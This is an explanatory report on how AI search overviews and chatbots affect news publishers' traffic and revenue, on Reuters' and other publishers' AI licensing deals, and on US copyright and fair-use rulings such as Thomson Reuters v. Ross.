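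The effect on Wikipedia was much smaller. Google launched overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until later, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. After the launch, English traffic fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German articles and 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month. Other researchers still quote a fall of 15 per cent from an earlier version of the paper, but the October 2026 version replaced that figure.

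The gap between 5 and 38 per cent arises partly because the two studies measured different things. The experiment measured the fall on searches that showed an overview. The Wikipedia figure is an average over every search that led to the English edition, which gets only about 40 per cent of its traffic from the United States. If the whole loss fell on American readers, their visits dropped by 12 to 14 per cent, and even that average includes searches that showed no overview. Wikipedia is also among the sources that overviews cite most, which may bring back some visits that a newspaper would not get. The Wikipedia data stop in December 2024, before the period when publishers reported their worst losses.

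### What happened to traffic across many sites

Chartbeat sells software that tracks readership for thousands of news and media sites. Its *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Total page views fell by only 6 per cent, from 7.64 billion a week in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, and 2024 had been an unusually busy election year. The company described the change as a redistribution rather than a collapse.

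That describes the total fairly, but it is less accurate about where the replacement readers came from. Chartbeat points out that internal traffic, meaning clicks from one page of a site to another, grew from about 38 to 41 per cent of page views. But internal traffic stayed close to 2.9 billion page views a week, so its share rose because other traffic fell. Visits from emails, apps and private messages did grow, from about 7 to 10 per cent of the total.

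Chatbots have replaced very little of the traffic publishers have lost. In Chartbeat's logs, page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled in a year, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1 per cent of page views. Chatbot users report more clicking than that suggests. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the source, which would be nearly half of the users. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys, so Chartbeat's logs are the better guide.

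Across all searches in the experiment, with and without AI Overviews, participants clicked through 0.64 times per search when the extension hid the overviews and 0.52 times when it did not, or 19 per cent less. Chartbeat's sites lost 34 per cent of their search traffic in a single year, which began seven months after the American launch of overviews. Unless overviews hurt news sites much more than other sites, they explain only part of that loss. AI Mode, the move to chatbots, changes in how Google ranks pages and the quieter news year could also have contributed. Discover traffic fell by 16 per cent over the same period, which overviews on search pages cannot explain.

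Some of the decline predates AI Overviews. Zhao and Berman found that total visits to large American newspaper sites began falling in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Until May 2024, direct visits declined while visits from search held steady. Afterward both declined, but Google also made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, so the timing does not separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of the ranking change.

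Figures for individual publishers often show larger declines. Ziff Davis, an American publisher of technology and games sites, said in November 2026 that its organic referrals from Google (visits from unpaid links) had fallen by about 37 per cent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Lee cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that 41 of the 50 largest news sites in the United States had fewer visits in August 2026 than a year before, with Newsweek down 72 per cent and Business Insider 42 per cent. These figures include declines from every cause, and a site that fell by 72 per cent while others hardly moved probably had problems of its own.

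France may soon provide a clearer test of whether AI answers reduce publishers' traffic, because Google introduced AI Overviews there only in late July 2026, long after it did in neighbouring countries. By October, French news sites were already reporting a sharp fall in traffic from Google, according to OUR(S)'s *Google AI Overviews met les sites d'information en difficulté*. Comparing them with similar sites in Germany or Belgium over the same months would provide stronger evidence than more reports of losses.

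### What Google says about clicks

Google disputes that overviews take traffic from publishers. It says that they make searching easier, so people search more, and that their links send visitors to useful pages. It has also said that total clicks to websites are stable. In August 2025, independent data from Chartbeat supported this, showing that 565 American and British news sites got a steady share of their traffic from Google, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported. But those data combined web search with Discover. In the NewzDash analysis, Discover's share of Google traffic nearly doubled over two years while web search's share almost halved, so growth in Discover could have hidden a fall in search. By December 2025, Chartbeat was recording falls in both.

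Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, says the lost visits were mostly "bounce clicks", in which someone opened a page, picked up one fact and left within seconds. Jamie McKaye's *The bounce-click defence is a measurement story, and Google is losing it* counts three times she has said this publicly. If she is right, losing those visits should do a publisher little harm, and the remaining visits should be longer on average.

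Agarwal and Sen found that people who saw overviews and still clicked through stayed no longer on the page than people who had no overviews, and were just as likely to leave immediately. The two groups also made about the same number of searches. The experiment therefore supports neither of Google's claims, that people search more and that the remaining clicks are better. Overviews didn't measurably benefit users either, since people without them were as satisfied with Google and found information as easily.

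The experiment lasted only two weeks, though, so it would miss a slow growth in searching over several years. Google can also point to an earlier dispute over Google News, which shows headlines and links. Publishers said it was taking their readers, but traffic to Spanish publishers fell when it closed in Spain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who review this research, think it applies poorly to overviews, because a headline sends people to the article and a full answer can replace it. They also cite a study in which activity on the discussion site Reddit rose after overviews appeared. Google's summaries cite Reddit unusually often, so at least one large site seems to have gained.

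### Advertising left before AI arrived

The news industry was in trouble long before ChatGPT, so it is reasonable to question why AI should get the blame. Galloni's lecture acknowledged journalism's older problems, including the loss of advertising to social media. Search also took a great deal of advertising from publishers. In 2024, search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in the United States, nearly 40 per cent of the country's internet advertising revenue.

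The earlier loss had a different cause. Advertisers moved to Google and Facebook, which could target particular people cheaply, and newspapers lost the money even while their online audiences grew. In return, the same companies sent them readers. AI answers reduce the number of readers sent, which was the benefit publishers had left. Google's own position hardly changes, since people in the experiment clicked on sponsored links just as often with overviews as without them.

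Newspapers were already in financial trouble before AI answers appeared, which weakens any claim that AI is destroying a healthy business. But the earlier decline also makes the new losses harder to absorb, because a newspaper that has already sold its building and closed its regional offices has little left to cut when search traffic falls by a third.

Lower traffic does not always mean lower income, either. Search fell from a majority of Condé Nast's visits to a quarter, but the company's revenue still rose in 2025 thanks to subscriptions, events and licences. The studies of clicks and visits above did not measure income, and the 4 per cent in the worked example depends on an assumed price. Xu and colleagues mention two cases of direct financial damage, though neither involves a news organisation with reporters in places such as Kyiv. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss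 of 70 per cent of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90 per cent.

### Why lost income could mean less reporting

Gathering news has high fixed costs. Reuters pays $250,000 for an armoured vehicle whether one client or a thousand use the resulting story. Once the story exists, copying or summarising it costs almost nothing.

News is hard to sell because anyone can copy the facts. Competition pushes their price towards the cost of copying them, so the organisation that paid for the reporting cannot earn its money back. Publishers have managed so far because copying took some time, readers had habits and favourite papers, and copyright kept rivals from using the same words. An AI system rewrites a story in seconds for each reader, as soon as they ask.

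On the lecture's figures, a website earning 2 cents a visit needs 12.5 million visits to pay for one armoured vehicle, and 50 million a year to cover the $1 million Reuters spends annually on safety gear. The site in the worked example loses about $96,000 a year to AI answers, less than two-fifths of the price of a vehicle. Pay, insurance and security for the 70 people who cover the war in Ukraine and Russia must cost far more than the equipment, and none of these costs fall when readership does.

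Fixed costs also affect what a publisher cuts. A newsroom that loses a tenth of its income must either keep or close a post such as its Kyiv correspondent's, and it is tempted to close whatever costs most for each reader it brings in. A court reporter may file stories for weeks before one is widely read, while a rewritten press release costs little and may attract many readers the same afternoon. Lost income could therefore reduce original reporting more than it reduces the number of articles.

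Xu and colleagues describe how this could also hurt the AI companies. If publishers produce less good material, overviews will have to rely more on social media posts, and the answers will get worse. This is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it happening. There is also no clear evidence so far that AI answers have reduced reporting, and Zhao and Berman found no drop in newsroom hiring relative to other jobs at publishers. Because publishers have fixed costs, a large enough loss of income would do serious harm, but this does not mean the loss is already that large.

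### Which publishers have most to lose

Sites that depend on advertising lose money when they lose visits. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in AI overviews carry display advertisements. The true share is probably higher, because they counted social media pages as having none. The share they measured was 60 per cent for sport and 37 per cent for politics. Sites that publish match times, product reviews and simple explainers are in the worst position, because they depend on search and a summary can often replace the whole page.

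Subscription titles have more time before AI answers reduce their income. Subscribers do not cancel as soon as they get a few answers from Google, and paywalls keep some of the text out of its reach. Of the tens of thousands of pages that overviews cited in spring 2026, the researchers found only 262 behind paywalls. But many subscribers first arrive as casual visitors from a search page, so if fewer visit, fewer will subscribe, and the loss may take a year or more to show in the accounts.

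Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years it fell by 60 per cent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 per cent at medium-sized sites and 22 per cent at sites with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which used Chartbeat's data. Not all the small sites are local papers, but many local papers are about that size. They have fewer readers who type in the address from habit, and less money for the apps and newsletters that would bring people back. Overviews also answer some of the simple questions that used to bring readers to a local paper. Trending searches in spring 2026 included school closings in particular places and tomorrow's weather. But Overviews cannot summarise a council meeting that only one reporter attended until that reporter writes about it.

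Publicly funded broadcasters such as the ABC can lose audience without losing income, at least until a government questions whether to keep funding a service that fewer people visit.

AI answers affect news agencies least directly, because their media clients pay a contract fee that does not depend on visits. If AI answers cost a newspaper 4 per cent of its revenue, Reuters may lose nothing that year. Reuters loses income when the newspaper negotiates a lower fee, drops the photo service, merges with another client or closes, and it can then lose a whole contract at once. Financial clients and AI licences give Reuters some protection that an agency selling only to newspapers does not have. But the cost of the 70 people in Ukraine and Russia does not fall when fewer newspapers share it.

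## What AI licensing deals contain and pay

An AI company that becomes a Reuters client helps pay for its reporters in Ukraine and Russia, as a newspaper client does. Reuters keeps ownership of its reports and licenses clients to use them in specified ways. A newspaper typically pays a regular fee for a continuous feed of text, pictures or video. It may publish anything from the feed with a credit to Reuters, but may not resell the material.

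In the transcript published by radioinfo, Galloni says that Reuters pays for "the origination" and licenses the result to "the organizations that have the audience". A popular chatbot also has an audience, so an AI licence largely extends Reuters's existing business to a new kind of client. But a newspaper prints a Reuters story more or less as Reuters wrote it, while a chatbot writes a new text every time someone asks.

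### "Represented, attributed, compensated"

Reuters does not publish its contracts, so Galloni's three conditions are the best guide to their terms. Reuters can easily check whether a newspaper has followed the ban on changing a report's editorial meaning, because both sides can look at the printed page. An AI company produces a different answer for each user, and Reuters sees those answers only if the contract gives it access to records or Reuters staff test the product.

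Suppose Reuters reports that a central bank "left open" a rate cut, and a chatbot tells a user that the bank promised one. If the chatbot used retrieval, engineers can check which passage the model received and see that it misread it. They can then change the model's instructions, though it may still repeat the mistake. If Reuters got the story wrong, the AI company can replace the article in its index so that later answers draw on the corrected version, but a model trained on the wrong version has no stored article to replace.

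Attribution has the same limit. A retrieval system records the passages it supplies, so it can name Reuters and link to the report. After training, engineers usually cannot tell which of many similar articles a model learned a fact from. Reuters can therefore enforce correction and credit only where an AI company retrieves its reports. For training, it can realistically demand little beyond payment and limits on use.

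She did not say how quickly a client must correct an error, what happens if it refuses, or whether Reuters may inspect the answers. How useful the conditions are depends on those details. At a webinar summarised in the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026), Sara Guaglione of the trade site Digiday urged reporters to ask similar questions about every new deal: how much of its archive the publisher hands over, how much control it keeps, and whether it knows what the AI company does with the material.

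### The Trust Principles

Galloni said that all of Reuters' commercial contracts follow the Trust Principles, which date from 1941. The British government was then pressing Reuters to serve the wartime national interest with what she called essentially propaganda. The owners refused, sold the company to a broader group of newspaper proprietors and committed it to integrity, independence and freedom from bias.

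An independent body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, now guards those principles. It holds a single Founders Share that can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Without that share, the Thomson family's holding company, which owns roughly 70 per cent of Thomson Reuters, would control it outright.

The principles also help to sell the news. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, has said archive licences reflect models' need to learn from accurate and unbiased information produced under the principles, according to Talking Biz News.

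But the principles bind Reuters and its owners, not its clients. If an AI company's chatbot distorts a report, Reuters has to rely on its contract, because the Founders Share carries no vote at that company. The principles would matter more if an AI company offered to renew a licence in return for gentler coverage.

### Reuters' known AI clients

Thomson Reuters first reported income from AI licences for the last quarter of 2023. TheWrap's *Thomson Reuters Credits AI Deals for Q4 Revenue Boost* reported that the buyers wanted the news archive to train AI tools, but that the company did not name them. The publicly named clients came later, and their known uses all involve current news.

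| Public since | AI company | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Not named | Training on the Reuters archive |
| October 2024 | Microsoft | Copilot Daily, a spoken summary of the news |
| October 2024 | Meta | Answers about current events in its chatbot, with links to Reuters |
| February 2025 | Amazon | News answers in Alexa+, a voice assistant |

Axios, which broke the news of the Meta agreement, described it as a multiyear deal but could not determine whether Meta may also train models on Reuters reports. None of the companies has published a price. Thomson Reuters received its largest disclosed payments before any of the named deals became public.

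### What Reuters earns from AI companies

Thomson Reuters divides its revenue into "recurring", from subscriptions and similar contracts, and "transactional", from one-off sales. Selling a copy of the archive for training is mostly transactional, while supplying fresh reports for a chatbot's answers can bring in money for as long as the contract runs.

On several calls with investors, Thomson Reuters has disclosed Reuters' one-off revenue from AI licences. In Thomson Reuters' *TRI Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), its finance chief, Mike Eastwood, gave $18 million for the last quarter of 2023 and $25 million for the first quarter of 2024. Third-quarter revenue was about $8 million in 2024 and about $7 million in 2025, calculated from the profits and profit margins given on the calls (Thomson Reuters, 2025). For the last quarter of 2025, Thomson Reuters (2026) gave $5 million.

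| Quarter | Reuters revenue | One-off AI licence income | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | $220m | $18m | 8% |
| January–March 2024 | $210m | $25m | 12% |
| July–September 2024 | about $196m | $8m | 4% |
| July–September 2025 | $207m | about $7m | 3% |
| October–December 2025 | about $229m | $5m | 2% |

AI licensing income arrives unevenly. Eastwood's total for the first nine months of 2024 was $33 million, which leaves almost nothing for the second quarter. Money.ca's *Thomson Reuters reports Q1 revenue up, raising revenue guidance for full year* (2024) attributes a 21 per cent rise in Reuters' first-quarter revenue mainly to AI licences. By the last quarter, revenue was $218 million, slightly lower than a year before. The company said the previous year's AI income had been largely one-off, according to Roush's *Reuters News reports slightly lower revenue* (2025).

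Archive licences are very profitable while they last, because Reuters has already paid for the reporting. Talking Biz News reported that the licences raised Reuters' revenue by 11 per cent and its adjusted earnings by 56 per cent in one early quarter.

Hasker told investors in late 2024 that the recurring part was growing and that it paid for uses "beyond model training", but he gave no figure in his presentation. The table therefore understates what AI companies pay Reuters by an unknown amount.

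#### The rise in late 2026

Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that Reuters earned $232 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 12 per cent from $207 million a year earlier. The Austrian news agency APA attributed the increase to higher licence income from the use of news in AI training (*Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an*, trend, 2026).

The revenue figure combines AI licences with everything else Reuters sells, so the AI share can only be estimated roughly. Excluding $7 million of one-off AI income, Reuters had revenue of about $200 million in the third quarter of 2025. Its underlying revenue grew at 4 to 6 per cent a year in the first half of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue excluding one-off AI income was $208 million to $212 million in the third quarter of 2026. The remaining $20 million to $24 million would be one-off AI income, about three times as much as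 the year before and close to the level of early 2024.

Most of the growth probably came from customers outside Thomson Reuters, because sales between the company's own divisions were $7 million, only $1 million more than a year earlier.

Reuters's growth also comes from sources other than AI. Its revenue rose from $196 million to $212 million in the first quarter of 2026, which Thomson Reuters (2026) attributed to higher agency revenue and a price increase in its contract with the London Stock Exchange Group. Reuters has supplied news to that group's data business since 2018, including under earlier owners. The 30-year contract was worth at least $325 million a year at the start. Even in its best quarters, the disclosed AI income was well below what this client pays.

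#### How much reporting the money would buy

The accounts also help show how far AI licences could cover the cost of reporting, which Galloni did not say in her lecture. In the year to June 2026, Reuters had revenue of about $880 million and adjusted earnings of about $172 million, so it cost roughly $700 million to run, including sales staff and technology as well as journalists.

The $12 million of one-off AI income from the second half of 2025 would buy 48 armoured vehicles at the price Galloni gave, or run all of Reuters for about six days. If the estimate is right, the AI income from a quarter like the third of 2026 would run it for ten to thirteen days. This is useful money for a business that made about $43 million a quarter, but newspapers, broadcasters and financial clients still pay for nearly all the reporting.

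### Thomson Reuters as an AI developer

Thomson Reuters builds its AI products for lawyers, accountants and tax specialists. In 2024 it bought Safe Sign Technologies, a start-up developing language models for legal work, and the acquisition led to its own large language model, Thomson. On a call in August, Thomson Reuters (2026) said the model had cost about $40 million. In the company's own tests, it matches the leading models on a broad range of general tasks and performs strongly on legal ones.

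Hasker said the cost was low because Thomson builds on open-source models that other developers give away, and because the quality of training data then matters far more than the quantity. He listed Reuters among the group's trusted content, alongside the legal databases Westlaw and Practical Law. His argument resembles Galloni's claim that good journalism is disproportionately valuable to models. But Hasker was promoting a legal product to investors and did not separate the contribution of news from that of lawyer-edited texts.

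The group pays for at least some of its own use of Reuters' work. Thomson Reuters (2026) recorded $3 million that Reuters earned in the first quarter of 2026 from licensing news for the group's other products. The company did not say which products these were, and an internal price is poor evidence of what an outside buyer would pay. Still, by recording these payments in its accounts, Reuters' parent accepts that developers should license news.

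The developers of open models often do not disclose what text they trained them on, and in his presentation Hasker did not name the models Thomson is built on. If those models' training data included news articles copied without permission, Thomson Reuters is benefiting from the practice that Galloni called plunder.

Thomson Reuters also treats its two main kinds of content differently. It sells news to the makers of general chatbots, while Hasker tells investors that Westlaw's edited legal material gives the company an advantage because rivals do not have it. The company sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for copying Westlaw material to train a competing product. A business that could keep its news equally exclusive might not want to license it, but Reuters stories appear on clients' websites within minutes.

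### Deals at other publishers

AI companies had signed only a handful of content licences by early 2023 and hundreds by 2026, according to Michael D. Smith, a Carnegie Mellon economist who spoke at the National Press Foundation's webinar. His count covers all kinds of content, not just news. Most deal prices are secret, and the few that are known come largely from journalists' sources.

The Associated Press signed an early agreement in July 2023 that let OpenAI use part of its text archive and gave the agency access to OpenAI's technology. That December, the German publisher Axel Springer, which owns Bild and Politico, agreed to let ChatGPT summarise its articles, including some behind paywalls, with links to the originals.

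The largest reported news deal of that period came in May 2024, between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products instead of cash. Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of People magazine, gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, according to Adweek. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. One year of those payments would roughly cover what Sulzberger said the Times had spent on its AI lawsuit.

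The table compares these sums with each recipient's total revenue in 2024, or in the year to June 2024 for News Corp.

| Recipient | AI income | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, from OpenAI | about $50m a year | $10.1bn | 0.5% |
| New York Times, from Amazon | $20m–$25m a year | $2.6bn | 0.8–1% |
| Dotdash Meredith, from OpenAI | at least $16m a year | about $1.8bn | 0.9% |
| Reuters, one-off AI income, October 2023 to March 2024 | $43m in six months | $430m | 10% |
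| Reuters, one-off AI income, July to December 2025 | $12m in six months | about $436m | 3% |

News Corp's share looks especially low because more than half of its revenue then came from books, property listings and pay television. The OpenAI money is about 1 per cent of News Corp's revenue from news alone. Each row for the other publishers covers only one buyer, and a publisher may have several. Reuters' 10 per cent came from an exceptional half-year of archive sales.

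#### Why AI companies sign

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the webinar that AI companies' licensing deals are a sign that the companies doubt they will win in court. "Otherwise, they wouldn't enter into those licensing relationships," he said. The Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for rights holders, co-sponsored the event.

Doubt about the law is a plausible motive for signing a licence, but a licence can also bring clean files with dates and authors attached, as well as the extra access and display rights that OpenAI mentioned in its evidence to the House of Lords. A company certain of winning every lawsuit might still pay for these, so signing a licence is weak evidence of what its lawyers think.

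Hodan Omaar, who works on AI policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, questioned the moral case for payment. She argued that other kinds of companies also profit from creative work without asking permission, so anyone who wants to change the rule should do so consistently. A fund manager who profits from trading on a Reuters story, for example, owes Reuters nothing beyond the subscription. Publishers can reply that the fund manager does not sell a rewritten version of the story to Reuters' other customers. This argument is strong when an AI product answers questions by rewriting the story, but weaker when a model has only learned from it how central banks behave.

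### Ways of charging

Most early deals were for a flat fee. Both sides know the amount in advance, but the publisher earns no more if use of its articles increases tenfold.

Payment per use avoids that problem. People Inc., formerly Dotdash Meredith, has such an agreement with Microsoft. The two sides must decide what counts as a use, which can greatly change the bill. For example, a system might retrieve twelve articles to answer one question, rely on four, name two and send the reader to none. The AI company also counts the uses, so the publisher needs a right to audit the records.

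Some AI companies offer publishers a share of revenue instead. Perplexity announced in August 2025 that publishers would receive 80 per cent of the income from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and set aside an initial $42.5 million. The start-up ProRata promises half of its revenue, divided according to its software's estimate of how much each source contributed to an answer. If a product earns little, even a large share of its revenue may be less than a flat fee from a big company.

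All these methods require someone to negotiate each deal. Marketplaces are meant to reduce that work. A publisher lists its content and terms once, and any AI developer on the marketplace can accept those terms. The start-up TollBit runs one, and Microsoft opened its own, the Publisher Content Marketplace, in February 2026.

#### Charging crawlers

In July 2025, Cloudflare, which can block crawlers on a publisher's behalf, introduced a way for publishers to charge AI crawlers. The publisher sets a price per page request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's servers reply with the price and "402 Payment Required", a web status code reserved decades ago but hardly used before then. If the crawler's operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare sends the page, collects the money and passes it to the publisher.

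The hypothetical site with 10 million monthly visits lost $7,980 a month to AI answers. At 1 cent a page, AI companies would have to pay for 798,000 page crawls a month to make up for that. A news site publishes far fewer new pages than that, so it would need several AI companies to crawl the same articles repeatedly, or a much higher price.

The method also charges AI companies for each copy of an article, although the publisher's loss comes from the answers they produce with it. A company can pay for an article once, store it and use it to answer ten thousand people. To prevent this, the publisher would have to forbid storage in its terms or charge for every answer.

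Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets a publisher state such terms in machine-readable form. A group including Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc. and Ziff Davis launched it in September 2025. The publisher links to its terms from its robots.txt file and can ask for credit, a subscription, or a payment each time a crawler takes the page or a model uses it in an answer. Like robots.txt, the terms do not stop a crawler from taking the page. But honest developers can see what to pay, and others will find it harder to claim in court that they did not know the terms. Barnett expected the eventual solution to combine law and technology in this way.

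### Local and small publishers

Nearly all the deals with known prices went to large companies. One reason is the fixed cost of a contract. If negotiating and supervising one costs an AI company $20,000, it will hardly notice the expense in a deal with News Corp, but it will not spend that much to license a weekly newspaper whose articles are worth $2,000 a year to it. At that rate, separate contracts with all 1,158 news publishers in Fan and colleagues' experiment would cost $23 million before any publisher received a fee.

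Barnett made the same point by comparing music with writing. A few companies own most recorded music, so licensing it is feasible, while the rights to written work are spread among many owners. News falls between the two, with a few large groups and agencies and thousands of small titles.

A small publisher also has little to withhold that an AI company needs. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that leaving one local paper out of the training data would not measurably change a model's general ability. The paper is more useful for retrieval, because it may have the only account of a council's decision to close a school. But few people ask about that school, so an AI company loses little by answering them badly.

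Supporters of marketplaces and shared licensing terms reply that these tools cut the cost of making a deal to almost nothing, just as a café can pay to play music without contacting each songwriter. This should help if AI companies take part. Payment per use would still favour coverage of popular subjects, as online advertising already does. Some governments are considering compulsory payment partly because voluntary deals leave out publishers like these.

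### What happens when a licence ends

An AI company that has trained a model on an archive can let the licence expire and keep using the model. Reuters' revenue dipped in late 2024 for roughly this reason. A contract can forbid the company to train later models on the same text, but the experiments with news in training data suggest it could probably find much of the information elsewhere.

Reuters' one-off income fell almost to nothing in mid-2024, recovered to $8 million in the next quarter, and seems to have jumped again in 2026. Either earlier buyers came back for newer material or new buyers appeared. These figures do not support the worst version of this worry, that each AI company will buy once and never return. But a newsroom cannot predict the next sale, so it cannot safely hire permanent staff on such income.

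A court ruling that training on published articles is fair use could also end the market for training licences, because AI companies would have no legal need to pay for them. They might still pay a little for tidy files and quick delivery. Barnett warned that free information could then get worse as its revenue dries up, with reliable information available mainly in paid products. Reuters would do better than most publishers, since its financial clients already pay for reliable news.

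Retrieval licences are less exposed to such a ruling because they cover future reports, which AI companies do not yet have. This favours publishers with a fast feed or a firm paywall. A newspaper that puts everything on the open web has less to sell, unless the courts also restrict the copying used to produce AI answers.

### Payment and editorial independence

Newsrooms that take money from AI companies also have to investigate them. Meta became a Reuters client in 2024, and in 2025 Reuters published a series of investigations into the company. The reporters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and that the company profited from large numbers of fraudulent advertisements. Meta changed the guidelines, and the series won a Pulitzer Prize. Galloni told her Sydney audience that Hasker had never tried to steer coverage, even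 when other parts of Thomson Reuters lost business because of it.

This is one case, and Reuters is unusually well protected because it has thousands of clients and a shareholder whose purpose is to defend its independence. A magazine that gets a tenth of its income from one AI company has neither. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the most likely form of influence, an editor deciding not to assign a story. Some publishers with OpenAI deals, including The Atlantic and Vox Media, disclose them in articles about the company so that readers can take the connection into account.

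The sums in the table suggest that few large publishers depend on AI money yet, since a newspaper could lose 1 per cent of its revenue without closing. But some deals, including those of News Corp and the Associated Press, also supply the AI company's tools. A newsroom that builds its daily work around those tools may find them harder to give up than the fee.

### Whether the fee makes up for lost readers

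A licence pays a publisher for its articles but does not bring back readers who get their answers from a chatbot. The publisher gains overall only if the fee is larger than the revenue it loses from those readers.

The hypothetical site earned $2.4 million a year and lost about $96,000 of it when AI answers appeared on 42 per cent of searches. A licence worth 1 per cent of revenue, like those of the larger publishers, would bring in $24,000, a quarter of the loss. At the lower rate of AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues found in trending searches, the site would lose about $31,000, and the licence would cover three-quarters of it. These figures apply only if a site of this size is offered a licence.

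A news agency has no such readers to lose when it licenses its reports, but its newspaper clients do. A newspaper that wants AI companies to pay can block their crawlers and wait for a better offer. But if Meta's chatbot can answer a reader's question from a licensed Reuters report instead, Meta has less reason to improve its offer to the newspaper. Reuters collects fees from both Meta and the newspaper, but it would lose the newspaper's fee if the newspaper could no longer afford its subscription.

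## What the courts have decided about unlicensed use

Galloni's phrase "licensed, not taken" implies that AI companies need permission to use news. Whether they do in the United States depends on copyright law, and judges have ruled differently on different products. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Reuters' parent company against a start-up that had copied the parent company's legal summaries. Two judges in California ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on books was fair use. The main case about news, between the New York Times and OpenAI, had no ruling on fair use by late November 2026.

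### Facts and wording

Copyright covers an article's wording but not the facts it reports. In 1991 the US Supreme Court applied this rule to a telephone directory whose listings a rival had copied, and held that nobody owns a name and number, however much work went into collecting them. The rule is awkward for a news agency, which spends money on armoured vehicles and generators to gather facts that copyright doesn't protect.

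Suppose Reuters reports that a central bank has raised its rate to 4.5 per cent, with two members voting against, and uses an original simile to describe how the governor read the statement. A chatbot may repeat the rate and the vote in its own words, but the simile belongs to Reuters. Copyright can also cover an original selection and arrangement of facts, so a summary that follows an article point by point may infringe without repeating a whole sentence. But if there are only a few natural ways to state a fact, the wording "merges" with the fact and anyone may use it. News agencies write many sentences of this kind, such as "The bank raised its rate to 4.5 per cent".

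Two judges in the same New York court have reached different results on AI summaries, more because the summaries differed than because the judges disagreed about the law. In April 2025 Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, because ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries were too unlike the newsroom's articles in style, length and sentence structure. That November, Colleen McMahon let the Guardian, Forbes and other publishers pursue a similar claim against the AI company Cohere. She found that their examples went beyond listing facts and plausibly copied the articles' expression.

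American news agencies once had some legal protection for the facts they reported. During the First World War, the International News Service took Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions and sold them to its own clients. In 1918 the Supreme Court barred the practice for as long as the news was fresh enough to sell. Federal copyright law now overrides most claims under this "hot news" rule, and Judge Stein dismissed the New York Times's claim for that reason.

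But an AI company first copies the articles, including their wording. It needs a licence for those copies or a legal defence, which in the United States is fair use.

### The four fair use factors

Judges weigh four factors together and look at each use separately, so training can be fair when retrieval is not.

Courts first consider the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of replacing the original. There is a good argument that training is transformative, since a developer may copy an article about mortgages to adjust a model that will later translate letters and write software. The argument is weaker for retrieval, because a chatbot that fetches this morning's report to tell someone what happened is using it for the purpose Reuters wrote it for. Both uses are usually commercial, which counts against them a little.

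The second factor, the nature of the work, favours AI companies in both cases because copyright protects factual writing less strongly than fiction. For the same reason, it protects an agency's market report less than a magazine essay. Judges seldom give this factor much weight.

Under the third fair use factor, courts consider how much of a work was copied. Training copies entire articles. But when the federal appeals court in New York approved Google's scanning of millions of books in 2015, it focused mainly on how much text Google showed the public, and Google showed only snippets. That approach favors AI developers whose models rarely repeat their training text. With retrieval, this factor can favor either side, because one answer may use a single figure from an article and another may condense all of it.

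The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. Training does not show readers anything, so by itself it does not draw them away from publishers. Harm from retrieval is easier to demonstrate, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment with Google's summaries. But a judge counts only harm that comes from copying protected expression, so a publisher's loss may not count if readers stay away because the summary gave them the facts.

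Two older rulings support publishers' case against unlicensed retrieval of their work. In 2013 a New York judge found that Meltwater, a monitoring service that sent clients excerpts of Associated Press stories, had not made fair use of them. In 2018 a New York appeals court ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television news and let subscribers search it and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search was somewhat transformative but held that TVEyes was providing something Fox News could have licensed. But both services delivered the original words or pictures, so a chatbot that rewrites them has a better defence.

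### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Ross was a start-up that built an AI search engine for lawyers. It asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought training material from another company, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

The supplier, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. The drafters graded the passages from "great" to "irrelevant" to train the software to recognize good answers. To write the questions quickly, they used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, written by Westlaw's editors.

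Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left most of the dispute to a jury, but reversed himself in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains that this made him the first American judge to decide whether using works as AI training data was fair use. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the court opinions, and found that Ross had plainly copied 2,243 of them. The second and third fair use factors favoured Ross, because headnotes involve little creativity and Ross never showed them to users. Bibas still rejected the fair use defence because he gave more weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, which both favoured Thomson Reuters. He counted harm to Westlaw and to a possible market for AI training data.

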